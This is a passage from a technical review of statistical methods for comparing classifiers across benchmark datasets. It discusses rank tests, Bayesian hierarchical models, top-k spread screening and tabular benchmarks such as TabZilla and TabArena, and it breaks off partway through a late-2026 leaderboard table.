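Boulesteix and colleagues examined three published comparisons of classifiers for gene-expression data, which used 6, 7 and 11 datasets. They found that σ was typically between 3 and 10 points, and concluded that most such comparisons have too few datasets to detect relevant differences.

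The required number of datasets depends strongly on the learners being compared. In a benchmark of 50 gene-expression datasets, Boulesteix and colleagues ran one learner with four different numbers of genes, using 300 random splits per dataset.

| Comparison | Mean difference in error | σ | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All genes and 500 genes | 3.8 points | 6 points | 0.00005 |
| All genes and 10 genes | 3.6 points | 10 points | 0.009 |
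| 10 genes and 20 genes | 0.9 points | 2 points | 0.0002 |

The smallest difference was highly significant because the two versions behaved so similarly that the difference between them hardly varied across datasets. A researcher could lower σ artificially by dropping datasets with unusual results, but Boulesteix and colleagues warn that this can bias the comparison substantially.

### Whether rank tests need fold variances

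Rank tests use only one mean score for each learner on each dataset, and Demšar argues that they need nothing more, as long as the scores are reliable. The datasets are independent, and the spread of the differences across them already includes the noise in each measurement. The correlation between folds, which causes so many false positives in tests on a single dataset, is therefore not a problem here.

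The argument is correct about false positives. If two learners are equally accurate on every dataset and the noise is symmetric, each measured difference is equally likely to favour either one, however noisy it is. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, simulated comparisons in which the median true difference was zero. The Wilcoxon test was significant about 5% of the time, as it should be, with any number of datasets from 10 to 50.

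However, ignoring the standard errors discards useful information. In an average rank, a win on D1 counts as much as a win on D4, although the D1 win could easily be luck. The requirement of reliable scores is also hard to meet on small datasets. In another simulation by Corani and colleagues, true differences were about 0.5 or 2 points, and the measured differences were typically off by 1.9 points even after ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation.

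With many datasets, the Wilcoxon test can detect differences too small to matter. In simulations where the median difference was half a point, the test was significant about 25% of the time with 50 datasets, and more often with more datasets. A non-significant result does not show that the learners are equally good, because the study may simply be too small.

Some researchers try to allow for noise by counting a win only if the difference on that dataset is significant. Demšar objects that if one learner beat another on all of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly, this method would score them zero to zero, even though luck could not explain all 1,000 wins. Weighting each difference by its precision gives noisy differences less influence but still counts them.

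### The hierarchical model

Standard significance tests cannot combine the fold scores of many datasets in one analysis, as *Time for a change* (2016) notes. The hierarchical model of Corani and colleagues does this for two learners. It describes the data at two levels:

1. On dataset i, the fold differences follow a normal distribution with mean δ_i and standard deviation σ_i. Any two of them have a correlation of 1/K, the value that the corrected t-test assumes.
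2. The true differences δ_i come from a Student t-distribution with centre δ₀ and spread σ₀. Its tails can be heavier than those of a normal distribution, so a few unusual datasets have less influence on the estimates.

The model places broad priors on the unknown quantities and updates them with the fold scores. Fold variance determines how much weight the model gives each dataset, and σ₀ plays the role of u in the compromise between the plain mean and precision weighting. The model estimates σ₀ from the data, so the researcher does not have to choose it.

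The model also revises the estimate for each dataset by moving it towards the overall mean. In a simplified version with normal distributions, the revised estimate is

w × measured difference + (1 − w) × overall mean, where w = σ₀²/(σ₀² + s²).

If σ₀ were 1 point on the invented table, w would be 0.10 for D1 and 0.86 for D4. A's lead on D1 would shrink from 2.7 points to 0.3, and B's lead on D4 would stay close to 0.3. This adjustment, called shrinkage, reduced the typical error in the simulation from 1.9 points to 1.3 with five datasets and to 1.1 with 50.

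Corani and colleagues define a region of practical equivalence to decide whether a difference matters. By default, they treat two learners as equivalent on a dataset if their true accuracies differ by less than 1 percentage point. Researchers can choose other limits, and should ideally show how the result depends on them.

The researcher then uses the model to predict how the two learners will compare on a new dataset. To do this, the researcher draws, say, 4,000 plausible combinations of δ₀, σ₀ and the tail parameter from the updated distributions. Each combination implies a probability that the first learner is better by more than 1 point, that the second is, and that they are equivalent. If the same outcome is the most probable under more than 95% of the combinations, the researcher declares it the result.

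This percentage is easy to misread. If every combination gave equivalence a probability of 65%, equivalence would be the most probable outcome every time and the percentage would be 100%, even though the learners would differ by more than 1 point on about a third of new datasets. A report should therefore also give the predicted probabilities.

With a median difference of zero and 50 datasets, the model classified the learners as equivalent in about 70% of simulations. With a median difference of half a point, it did so in about 40%. It never classified either learner as better in these two experiments. However, it had less power than the Wilcoxon test when the true difference was only slightly more than 1 point. Above 2 points, it detected differences about as often.

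The invented table has too few datasets for a firm answer. In the simplified version, the probability that A and B differ by less than 1 point on a new dataset is about 98% if σ₀ is zero and 57% if σ₀ is 1 point. Four differences are too few to distinguish between these values, so the prior distribution for σ₀ would strongly affect the result. With dozens of datasets, this model is the best of the rules discussed here for comparing two learners, because it uses the fold variances and can also provide evidence of equivalence.

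### The probability of a rank reversal

A rank reversal occurs when two learners change order after someone redraws the data or the splits. Suppose that A's true lead on a dataset is d, and that the measured lead is normally distributed around d with standard error s. The measured order is wrong when the measured lead falls below zero, which happens with probability

Φ(−d/s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

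If the true lead on D1 equals the observed 2.7 points, about 25% of studies of new samples like D1 would put B ahead, given by Φ(−0.69) with the corrected standard error of 3.9 points. But the true lead is unknown. If it is equally likely to be above or below the observed lead, with the same standard error, the variance of a new study's observed lead doubles and the probability rises to 31%.

Larger datasets are not necessarily safer, because the gaps on them may also be smaller. With the binomial standard errors, the probabilities for D2, D3 and D4 are 20%, 32% and 23%. The same formula applies to an average over datasets, and it gives 17% for the plain mean over all four, where d and s are both about 1 point.

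Rank reversals at the top become more likely as the number of close learners grows. Suppose one learner is truly the best, all the others trail it by the same amount, and every pair has the same d/s of 0.69 as A and B on D1.

| Number of learners | Probability that the best learner does not rank first |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 67% |

With ten learners this close, the one at the top of the table is probably not the best.

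### How design choices change the conclusions

The formula accounts for variation from redrawing the data, but researchers may also reach different conclusions because they designed their experiments differently. Raeder, Hoens and Chawla (2010), in *Consequences of Variability in Classifier Performance Estimates*, varied the performance metric, the datasets, the type of cross-validation and the number of repeats. All four significantly affected the conclusions, including the results of statistical tests. The effects were often predictable and depended on how stable and how similar the learners were.

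Moreno-Torres, Sáez and Herrera later measured how well a single cross-validation reproduces the result of many, in *Study on the Impact of Partition-Induced Dataset Shift on k-fold Cross-Validation* (2012). They compared nine learners on 27 datasets of 80 to 5,644 examples, averaging each learner's AUC over 200 cross-validations and applying the Wilcoxon test to every pair. For the 19 pairs that differed significantly at the 10% level, they repeated the test with single cross-validations.

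| Cross-validation | Single experiments that matched the reference | Experiments until the average was stable |
|---|---|---|
| Two folds, five repeats | 31.5% | 18 |
| Five folds, two repeats | 39.8% | 37 |
| Ten folds, one run | 45.3% | 60 |

The low percentages are less alarming than they look because the matching rule was very strict. An experiment counted as a match only if its p-value was at least as low as the reference p-value, which for some pairs was below one in ten million. An experiment whose p-value was equally likely to fall above or below the reference would match only half the time. Most of the failures therefore need not be rank reversals or even non-significant results.

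The differences between the rows are more informative, since all three designs require ten fits. Two-fold cross-validation matched least often, perhaps because it trains on only half the data. When Moreno-Torres and colleagues placed similar examples of the same class in different folds, the average match rate over the three designs rose from 39% to 53%.

The last column uses a criterion from Raeder and colleagues, under which cross-validation is repeated until another repetition barely changes the running averages. This took about 180 fits per learner and dataset with two folds and about 600 with ten. All of these experiments, including the 200 reference runs, reused the same 27 samples, so a stable average is not necessarily accurate.

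## Using the spread among the top k learners to flag unreliable datasets

The best learners on a dataset often have very similar scores. If cross-validation noise alone would produce gaps of that size, the dataset gives no reliable information about which of them is best. A researcher can check this by comparing the spread of the k best scores with the noise. The machine-learning literature does not appear to have a standard procedure called "top-k variance screening", and the closest published measure, from text classification, does not account for noise. The screen described below does, but no published study appears to have tested it.

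### A measure from text classification

In *Are All the Datasets in Benchmark Necessary?*, Xiao, Fu and colleagues (2022) examined which datasets still separate the best language-processing systems. For each dataset, they computed the top-k spread, which is the sample standard deviation of the k highest scores. For example, scores of 88, 92 and 93 have a mean of 91, so the deviations are −3, 1 and 2 and the spread is √(14/2), or about 2.65. They interpret a larger spread as a sign that the dataset separates systems better.

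A scaled version of the spread multiplies it by the difference between a perfect score and the mean score. In the example, this is 2.65 × (100 − 91), or 23.8. A third measure, the hit rate, requires the individual predictions. For each pair of systems, the researcher repeatedly draws a sample of the test examples and counts how often the system that won on the full test set also wins on the sample. The hit rate is the average over all pairs.

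Xiao and colleagues ran the pretrained model BERT, two recurrent networks and a convolutional network on nine text datasets. The table gives results for six of the datasets. Its third column is a new calculation from the published scores that leaves out the worst system on each dataset.

| Dataset | Spread of all four | Spread of the best three | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 4.27 | 4.65 | 0.91 |
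| IMDB | 2.33 | 2.19 | 0.87 |
| ADE | 1.77 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| ATIS | 1.42 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Yelp | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| DBpedia | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.68 |

Across the nine datasets, the rank correlation with the hit rate was 0.83 for the spread and 0.73 for the scaled version. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the spread, which anyone can compute from a leaderboard, is a fairly reliable substitute for a test that requires every prediction. They pointed out that DBpedia, with more than 3,000 citations, separated the systems worst, while the rarely used ADE and ATIS did better.

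The praise for ADE and ATIS depends on the choice of k. On both datasets, the convolutional network scored about three points below the other systems, which accounts for most of the spread. The top three systems on ATIS are within 0.33 points of each other. With k = 3, Yelp has a larger spread than ADE or ATIS, which is consistent with its higher hit rate.

When applied to the top five entries on public leaderboards, the measure gave low values for two datasets in the GLUE benchmark (SST-2 and STS-B) and two in the multilingual benchmark XTREME (BUCC and PAWS-X). The XTREME organisers removed BUCC and PAWS-X from the benchmark's next version. Xiao and colleagues picked ten recent papers that used low-spread datasets and found that only two included a significance test.

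They also tried to predict the spread from dataset properties such as average sentence length, without training any systems. On 287 held-out datasets, the predictions had rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.77 with the actual spreads. However, the held-out and training datasets were pieces of the same original datasets, so predictions for a truly new dataset may be worse.

### Adding the noise

Suppose that k learners are equally good on a dataset. Each measured accuracy is then the same true accuracy plus noise with variance σ². Let r be the correlation between the noise of any two learners, which is usually positive because they share test examples. As with the fold variance, the part of the noise that the scores share cancels, so

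expected squared spread = σ²(1 − r).

If the true accuracies differ, their sample variance adds to this amount. The noise level, σ√(1 − r), is therefore the natural yardstick for the spread. The screen has five steps:

1. Choose k and the list of candidate learners before looking at the results.
2. Compute the top-k spread from the learners' mean accuracies.
3. Estimate the noise level.
4. Divide the spread by the noise level.
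5. Flag the dataset if the ratio is below a threshold that equally good learners would exceed only 5% of the time.

If the noise is normally distributed and the k learners were fixed in advance, (k − 1) times the squared ratio follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The threshold is 1.96 for k = 2, 1.73 for k = 3, 1.54 for k = 5 and 1.37 for k = 10.

A researcher who has kept the predictions can estimate the noise level by counting disagreements, as in McNemar's test. If pairs of learners disagree on an average share d of the n examples, σ²(1 − r) is approximately d/(2n). With this estimate, the screen is the same as Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two classifiers. Neither test accounts for training instability, so the screen will pass some datasets that it should flag.

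Fold scores also give an estimate of the noise level, which is the standard error of the difference between two learners divided by √2. For A and B on the invented dataset D1, the corrected t-test gave a standard error of 3.9 percentage points, so the noise level is about 2.8 points. The top-three spread on D1 is 2.0 points. If the other pairs have a similar standard error, the ratio of spread to noise is 0.7 and the screen flags D1.

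### The screen on the invented table

The next table shows the screen applied to learners A, B and C, with σ set to the binomial standard deviation of A's accuracy and r set to three possible values. On D1, two learners would disagree about 10 times if r = 0.75 and about 20 times if r = 0.5.

| Dataset | Top-three spread | σ | Ratio if r = 0 | Ratio if r = 0.5 | Ratio if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
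| D1 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| D2 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| D3 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| D4 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The raw spread is smallest on D4 and largest on D1, which is the smallest and least reliable dataset. A researcher who kept the datasets with the largest spreads would therefore choose D1 first. Dividing the spread by the noise ranks D4 first instead.

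With the threshold of 1.73, the screen flags D1 and D2 for all three values of r. They would pass only if r were above about 0.85. D4 always passes. The result for D3 depends on r, which is a good reason to estimate r from the predictions instead of guessing it.

A flag is weak evidence that the learners are equally accurate. With k = 3, a dataset goes unflagged only about 23% of the time when the spread of the true accuracies equals the noise level, and about 72% of the time when the spread is twice the noise level.

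### Choosing k and the learners

A researcher who chooses k after seeing the results can often get the answer they want. With k = 2 and r = 0.5, the screen flags all four invented datasets. D4 passes at k = 3 only because C is clearly behind A and B, whose 0.3-point gap is well within the noise. The relevant choice for identifying the single best learner is k = 2. A larger k is suitable for checking whether there are any real differences among the leading learners, but a pass does not show which ones differ.

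The k best scores from a longer list tend to lie closer together than the scores of k learners chosen in advance. For the best three of ten equally good learners with normally distributed noise, the expected squared spread is about 0.3 times σ²(1 − r). The threshold of 1.73 is then far too strict, and the screen will flag many datasets with real differences.

A short simulation can correct the threshold. The researcher draws ten random scores with the estimated noise level, keeps the best three, records their spread and repeats this several thousand times. The 95th percentile of these spreads is the new threshold. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the k learners from their results on other datasets and keep the original threshold.

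Neither correction removes the upward bias in the winning score. On D1 with r = 0.5, the highest-scoring of ten equally good learners would score on average 3.3 points above its true accuracy. A researcher who needs an unbiased estimate for the winner has to test it on new data.

### When the tie is real

The screen also flags datasets on which the best learners are equally good, no matter how precise the measurements are. Suppose three learners score close to 90% on 50,000 test examples, with a spread of 0.1 points. With r = 0.5, the noise level is also about 0.1 points, so the screen flags the dataset, even though the results indicate that the three learners differ by at most a few tenths of a point. D1 has a similar ratio, but its results are consistent with differences of several points.

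A researcher should report the noise level next to every flag, because it distinguishes tied learners from an unreliable dataset. If the noise is far below the smallest difference that matters in practice, the learners are effectively tied. If it is comparable to that difference or larger, the dataset is too small or too noisy to show whether the learners differ by an amount that matters.

A real tie can have several causes. The task may be so easy that every good learner is nearly perfect, or all the learners may have reached the limit the features allow. Wrong labels can also limit the learners' scores. Xiao and colleagues suggest this explanation for CoNLL-2003, a popular dataset for finding names in text, which had the lowest spread of the six they examined for that task.

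### What to do with a flagged dataset

The simplest response is to report a tie. On D1 and D2, each learner would get a rank of 2. B ranks first on D3 and D4, so its average rank over the four datasets would be 1.5, compared with 2.0 for A and 2.5 for C. Without the ties, A and B both averaged 1.5. Reporting ties is sensible in a table for individual datasets, but in a combined ranking it is open to Demšar's objection to counting only significant wins.

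More splits help if much of the noise comes from how the researcher divided the data. Some suites set the number of repeats by dataset size. *OpenML-CTR23* (Fischer, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) presents a regression suite that uses ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation for datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples, one ten-fold run for those with 1,000 to 10,000, and a single split for larger ones. On D1, repeats would not remove the noise from having only 150 examples. The researcher should also fix the number of repeats in advance, since adding them until the flag disappears would favour lucky results.

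Collecting more data addresses the cause, but it is impossible for most public datasets. With r = 0.5, D1 would need about 485 examples to pass if the spread stayed at 2.0 points. The spread might well shrink, though, because part of it is probably noise.

Dropping flagged datasets is the riskiest response. A's mean over all four datasets is 1.0 point higher than B's, but without D1 and D2, B's mean would be 0.4 points higher than A's. The two remaining datasets are also the largest, so the comparison would exclude the small tables on which A may have an advantage.

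Dropping datasets also exaggerates the differences that remain. Suppose one learner's true lead is 1 point on every dataset and the measured lead has a standard error of 2 points. With k = 2, the screen would keep about 8% of the datasets. The average measured lead on those datasets would be about 4 points, because a dataset can pass only if noise has enlarged the gap.

It is usually better to keep a flagged dataset in the combined analysis, weighted by its precision as in the hierarchical model, and to mark it as unresolved in the table of individual results. A researcher who wants to exclude datasets should use a rule that does not depend on the learners' scores, such as a minimum dataset size.

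### How benchmark suites choose their datasets

Some suites already select datasets by the results of the learners they are meant to compare.

| Suite | Number of examples | Use of learners' results |
|---|---|---|
| TabZilla | 148 to about 1 million, with no stated minimum | Keeps datasets with large gaps between learners |
| OmniTabBench | 100 to 2 million | Keeps datasets that are neither too easy nor too hard |
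| OpenML-CC18 | 500 to 100,000 | Removes datasets that a decision tree classifies perfectly |
| TabArena | 500 to 250,000 for training | None |
| Collection by Ye and colleagues | At least 500 | None for the full collection, but two subsets rely on them |

TabZilla comes closest to a top-k screen. McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, ran 19 learners on 176 datasets and released the 36 "hardest". Each of the 36 meets at least one of three conditions:

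- The best simple baseline, such as a decision tree or a linear model, is at least 20% behind the best learner in log loss.
- The fourth-best learner is at least 7% behind the best.
- Boosted trees are at least 10% behind the best.

The second condition measures a gap among the top four but does not compare it with the noise. If all 19 learners were equally good, chance would on average put the fourth-best about a quarter of the way from the best score to the worst. Noise is greatest on small datasets, and four of the 36 have fewer than 500 examples. Three of these (lymph with 148, heart-h with 294 and colic with 368) qualify only through the second condition. Lymph and heart-h barely qualify, with gaps of 8% and 7%.

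McElfresh and colleagues added the third condition because the first two had mostly selected datasets on which boosted trees did best. This made the suite more varied, but it also means the balance between boosted trees and other learners partly reflects the selection rules. An average rank over the 36 datasets therefore does not estimate how the learners would rank on typical tabular datasets.

*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) filters datasets by the level of the scores instead of the gaps between them. Jiang and colleagues ran four models on 3,847 datasets and kept the 3,030 on which at least one model scored between 0.1 and 0.9, using F1 (which combines precision and recall) for classification and R² for regression. They wanted to remove trivial and hopeless tasks, including some where a language model had picked the wrong target column.

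This filter can disadvantage a weaker model. If the other three models score above 0.9 on an easy dataset, the dataset stays in the suite when the fourth scores 0.85 and drops out when it scores 0.95. The suite therefore keeps only the easy datasets on which the fourth model does poorly. The scores are also noisy, since Jiang and colleagues used a single split with 20% of the data for testing. A dataset of 100 examples has only 20 in its test set, so one changed prediction moves accuracy by five points.

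TabArena avoids these problems by selecting datasets by other criteria. Erickson and colleagues required, for example, that a dataset come from a real prediction task, that random splits suit the task, and that the data not originate as images or other non-tabular material. Several criteria involve human judgement, so the organisers publish their notes on every dataset. Only 9 of the 72 datasets in OpenML-CC18 meet the criteria.

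Setting a minimum dataset size excludes the noisiest datasets without using any results, but it is a crude substitute for the screen. With 500 examples, an accuracy of 84% and r = 0.5, the noise level is 1.2 points, so the top three learners would still need a spread of about 2 points for the dataset to pass.

The fifth collection in the table has more than 300 datasets. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2024) selects two subsets of 45 datasets each from the full set. One contains datasets that favour either tree-based methods or neural networks, and is meant for testing whether a change helps neural networks. The other reproduces the overall ranking of the methods. Because the selection used those methods' scores, the agreement is partly a result of the selection and may be weaker for a method developed later.

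### Subsets chosen by item variation

Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation*, examined how the choice of datasets affects a ranking, using item response theory. Exam designers use this theory to estimate the ability of students and the properties of questions together. Here the classifiers are the students and the test examples are the questions. The probability that a classifier with ability θ gets an example right is

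c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the difficulty of the example, a is its discrimination (how sharply it separates strong classifiers from weak ones) and c is the chance of a lucky guess.

They fitted this model to 60 datasets from OpenML-CC18. The ten easiest had the highest average discrimination, 20.1, and the ten hardest had an average of −2.4. High discrimination is different from a large top-k spread, because an easy dataset can separate poor classifiers from adequate ones without separating the best from one another.

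Next, they selected the 30 datasets whose examples varied least in difficulty and the 30 whose examples varied most. They rated the classifiers on each subset with Glicko-2, a rating system related to Elo that also gives a margin of error.

| Classifier | Rating, low variation | Rating, high variation |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1809 | 1637 |
| Neural network | 1762 | 1715 |
| Support vector machine | 1744 | 1716 |
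| Nearest neighbours | 1667 | 1644 |
| Decision tree | 1561 | 1554 |
| Naive Bayes | 1557 | 1440 |

The random forest ranked first on the low-variation subset and fourth on the other. Cardoso and colleagues recommend a low-variation subset as a fairer benchmark that needs less computation, and they conclude that the random forest is the strongest of the six learners.

The evidence for this is weak. The 95% intervals of the random forest and the support vector machine overlap on both subsets, so noise could explain their change in rank. Glicko-2 ratings also depend on the order of the datasets. When Cardoso and colleagues used all 60 datasets, the support vector machine came first in one order and the random forest in another. They did not compare their subsets with random halves of the suite, which might have changed the ranking just as much.

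Another reason for doubt is that an artificial classifier that was always right came first on the low-variation subset but sixth on the other, behind five real classifiers. Cardoso and colleagues attribute this to examples with negative discrimination, which weak classifiers get right more often than strong ones, and suggest that the datasets may be faulty. But the method may be at fault, since it rated a perfect classifier below imperfect ones. They also judged the subsets partly by whether the ranking looked as expected, which tends to favour datasets that confirm existing beliefs.

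### Choosing a subset before seeing the results

Small subsets can produce contradictory rankings even when they are chosen at random. In *Towards Quantifying the Effect of Datasets for Benchmarking*, Kohli, Feurer and colleagues (2024) ran 11 learners on 187 classification datasets, recomputed the ranking on random subsets of increasing size, and found it very unstable on small subsets. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues found that the leader sometimes changed on random subsets of fewer than 50 of their 3,030 datasets. Yet 17 of the 27 dataset collections that Kohli and colleagues reviewed used only two to ten datasets in their main experiments.

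If a full benchmark takes too much computation, a researcher can choose a subset of its datasets using properties known beforehand, such as the number of examples and features. A learner's lucky results then cannot influence the choice. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. One, farthest-first selection, starts with an unusual dataset and repeatedly adds the one least similar to those already chosen.

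On 112 time-series datasets, the best of these methods needed only five datasets to reach a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. On 30 datasets for recommender systems, the improvement over random selection was small and usually not significant. The approach works only if the learners rank similarly on datasets with similar properties.

*TABMF* (Kamel, Atienza et al., 2026) used a pretrained model to summarise each tabular dataset as a list of numbers. It grouped 144 classification datasets into three clusters and took one representative from each. The ranking of ten classifiers on these three datasets had an average correlation of 0.929 with the full ranking. The correlation was 0.709 with hand-designed summary statistics instead of the pretrained model.

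Even with a correlation of 0.929, the subset can misrank the top learners. If the best of ten classifiers dropped to fourth place and the others kept their order, the correlation would still be 0.927. A subset chosen this way may be good enough to eliminate weak learners early, but choosing among the leading ones requires the full suite. Even a perfect match would reproduce any errors that cross-validation noise has caused in the full suite's ranking.

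## Checking the published conclusions of small tabular benchmarks

Papers that compare many learners often end with a conclusion such as "random forests are the best classifiers". Six questions help a reader judge whether such a conclusion would survive a new sample of data:

1. How many datasets are there, and how small are they?
2. How many test splits does each dataset have, and do all learners share them?
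3. How did the researchers tune each learner, and on which examples?
4. Which rule combines the datasets, and what happens when a result is missing?
5. Does the reported uncertainty allow for a change of datasets, or only for a change of splits?
6. Which claims are larger than that uncertainty?

The conclusions of five large benchmarks differ widely. *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* (Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues, 2014) compared 179 classifiers. *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (Wainer, 2016) compared fewer learners on almost the same data. TabZilla and TabArena followed, and then *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, November 2026) compared 23 models on biomedical tables.

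| Benchmark | Datasets | Test splits per dataset | Settings tried per learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández-Delgado and colleagues | 121, with 10 to 130,064 examples | 4 | Varies, sometimes only the default |
| Wainer | 115, with at least 100 examples | 2 | About 24 |
| TabZilla | 176, with up to 1,025,009 examples | 10 | Up to 30 |
| TabArena | 51, with 748 to 150,000 examples | 30 below 2,500 examples, otherwise 9 | Up to 201 |
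| TabBioMed | 94, with up to 226,342 examples | 5 up to 500 examples, otherwise usually 1 | Up to 101 |

### Random forests and support vector machines

Most of the 121 datasets in the 2014 comparison by Fernández-Delgado and colleagues were small. According to the sizes listed in the paper, 76 had fewer than 1,000 examples, and 55 of those had fewer than 500. The best random forest, which averages many randomised decision trees, reached 94.1% of the maximum accuracy. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which can draw curved boundaries between classes, reached 92.3%. The difference was not statistically significant.

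The "maximum accuracy" on a dataset is the highest score any of the 179 classifiers achieved, so it includes luck. Suppose 179 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 84%, ran on a dataset like D1, and the noise in their scores had a correlation of 0.5. The luckiest would score about 90%, and an average one would reach about 94% of that maximum. The random forest's 94.1% of the maximum therefore does not mean that it fell 6% short of what was possible. This inflation affects both learners alike, so it does not explain the gap between them.

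Fernández-Delgado and colleagues also called the random forest "clearly the best family", since three of the five best classifiers were random forests. Wainer objects that they used paired t-tests to compare the leader with the next nine classifiers, apparently without correcting for the number of comparisons. Even so, several runners-up did not differ significantly from the leader. With 179 classifiers and 121 datasets, the Nemenyi test would require two classifiers' average ranks to be about 30 places apart for the difference to be significant.

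Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016) pointed out in *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?* that the 2014 study had no separate test set, because some of the examples used to choose settings were also used for testing. The study also left out runs that ended in errors. Wainberg et al. concluded that the study's own statistical tests did not show random forests to be more accurate than support vector machines or neural networks.

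Wainer divided each dataset into halves, chose settings by five-fold cross-validation within one half, and tested on the other, which kept the test examples out of the tuning. He then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. The three best learners were random forests, the Gaussian support vector machine and gradient boosting, which adds small trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The differences among the three were not significant under the Nemenyi test.

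Wainer also asked whether the differences were large enough to matter, treating a change in error rate below 0.0112 (1.12 percentage points) as irrelevant. A Bayesian analysis gave a high probability that the differences among the top three don't matter in practice, which is stronger evidence of a tie than a high p-value.

The threshold is useful for a whole suite but too small for most of the individual datasets in it. If two equally accurate learners disagree on 10% of examples, the standard error of their difference in accuracy is 1.12 points on a dataset of about 800 examples. On smaller datasets, noise alone would often produce a gap above the threshold.

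Wainer turned 65 multiclass datasets into two-class ones by sorting the classes by name and assigning them alternately to two new classes. In a dataset of red wines with six quality grades, this puts neighbouring grades in opposite classes. Such tasks may favour learners that can draw complicated boundaries. That would help all three leaders, so the tie among them is more believable than their lead over simpler learners.

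### Neural networks and boosted trees

McElfresh and colleagues concluded from TabZilla that researchers give too much attention to whether neural networks or boosted trees are better. On many datasets, the two families performed almost equally, or light hyperparameter tuning of boosted trees mattered more than the choice of family.

The claim that many differences are small is fairly safe, because noise tends to widen measured gaps. McElfresh and colleagues also found that boosted trees perform better on irregular data, such as heavily skewed features. This claim needs more caution because they examined dozens of dataset properties, and with that many, some will appear to explain the results by chance.

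TabZilla includes large tables, but Knauer, Grimm and Rodner (2024) restricted *PMLBmini* to 44 two-class datasets with at most 500 examples. They tested deep neural networks and automated machine-learning (AutoML) systems, which search over many learners and settings. Both often failed to do noticeably better than logistic regression.

That conclusion fairly describes individual datasets, but it does not show that logistic regression is equally good on average. When two learners disagree on 10% of 200 examples, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a real advantage of 2 points would usually go undetected. The average difference over all 44 datasets is much more precise. If the measured differences had a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of their average would be 0.6 points.

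On biomedical datasets, Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues likewise found that simple baselines, including linear models, were more competitive when there were many features per example. The rank correlation was 0.435 and remained significant after correction for 180 comparisons.

### Validation and ensembling in TabArena

How researchers tune a learner can matter more than which learner they choose. In *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined prominent studies that took their datasets from OpenML. They describe three problems: poor methods of choosing settings, missing strong baselines, and unsuitable preprocessing.

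Nine of the thirteen earlier benchmarks that Erickson and colleagues reviewed chose settings on a single validation split. If 100 of 500 training examples are held out, the measured accuracy of a setting whose true accuracy is 84% has a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so the setting that scores best out of 200 does so partly by luck. TabArena instead uses eight-fold cross-validation inside each training set, so all 500 examples help to judge each setting and the binomial standard deviation falls to 1.6 points.

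For most learners, TabArena also keeps the eight models from these inner folds and averages their predictions. When Erickson and colleagues replaced the inner cross-validation with a single validation split, the results greatly underestimated every learner's performance, and the ranking shifted in favour of learners that already average several models internally.

A second kind of averaging, which Erickson and colleagues call post-hoc ensembling, has an even more visible effect. The researcher takes a weighted average of the predictions from several settings of a learner, instead of keeping only the best setting. The table gives Elo ratings from TabArena's first leaderboard in 2025. RealMLP, TabM and ModernNCA are neural networks, and the others are boosted trees.

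| Learner | Default setting | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |
| TabM | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| CatBoost | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
| XGBoost | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 |
| ModernNCA | 1302 | 1404 | 1435 |

CatBoost ranks first in the first two columns and fourth in the last. RealMLP ranks last of the six after tuning but first after ensembling, a gain of 220 points. The 95% intervals extend only 20 to 35 points on either side of these ratings, so noise cannot explain the gain. Two papers could therefore correctly report different winners if one compared only tuned learners and the other only ensembles.

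The order at the top of the last column is much less certain. The intervals for RealMLP (1542 to 1595), TabM (1523 to 1573) and LightGBM (1506 to 1561) all overlap, though RealMLP's lies above CatBoost's, which ends at 1514. The limits are rough because Erickson and colleagues used 100 bootstrap rounds, so each limit depends on the two or three most extreme rounds. In their Nemenyi tests, the leading group of learners with no significant differences always included at least one neural network and one boosted-tree learner.

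TabPFNv2, a pretrained model, could run on only 33 of the 51 datasets, and Erickson and colleagues gave it the score of a default random forest on the other 18. Its tuned and ensembled version won outright on 11 datasets, more than any other entry, but ranked eleventh by Elo. It led by a wide margin on the 33 datasets it could handle, so its overall rank reflects the replacement rule more than its accuracy on small tables.

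### The leaderboard in late 2026

Tabular foundation models have since come to lead TabArena. These are neural networks trained in advance on a very large number of tables, often artificial ones. For a new table, such a model takes the labelled examples as input and predicts the remaining labels without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that every method in TabArena's top ten in September was either a foundation model with default settings or a highly optimised AutoML system.

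The table below shows selected entries from the October 2026 leaderboards reproduced in *TabAbax*, which leave out AutoML systems. Brackets contain the reported error range. TabArena's overall rating includes regression datasets, so the last column adds the classification results from BeyondArena. The two suites set their scales differently, so only gaps within a column are comparable.

| Entry | TabArena, all 51 datasets | BeyondArena, 98 classification datasets |
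|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1957 (1858–2118) | 1405 (1351–1465) |
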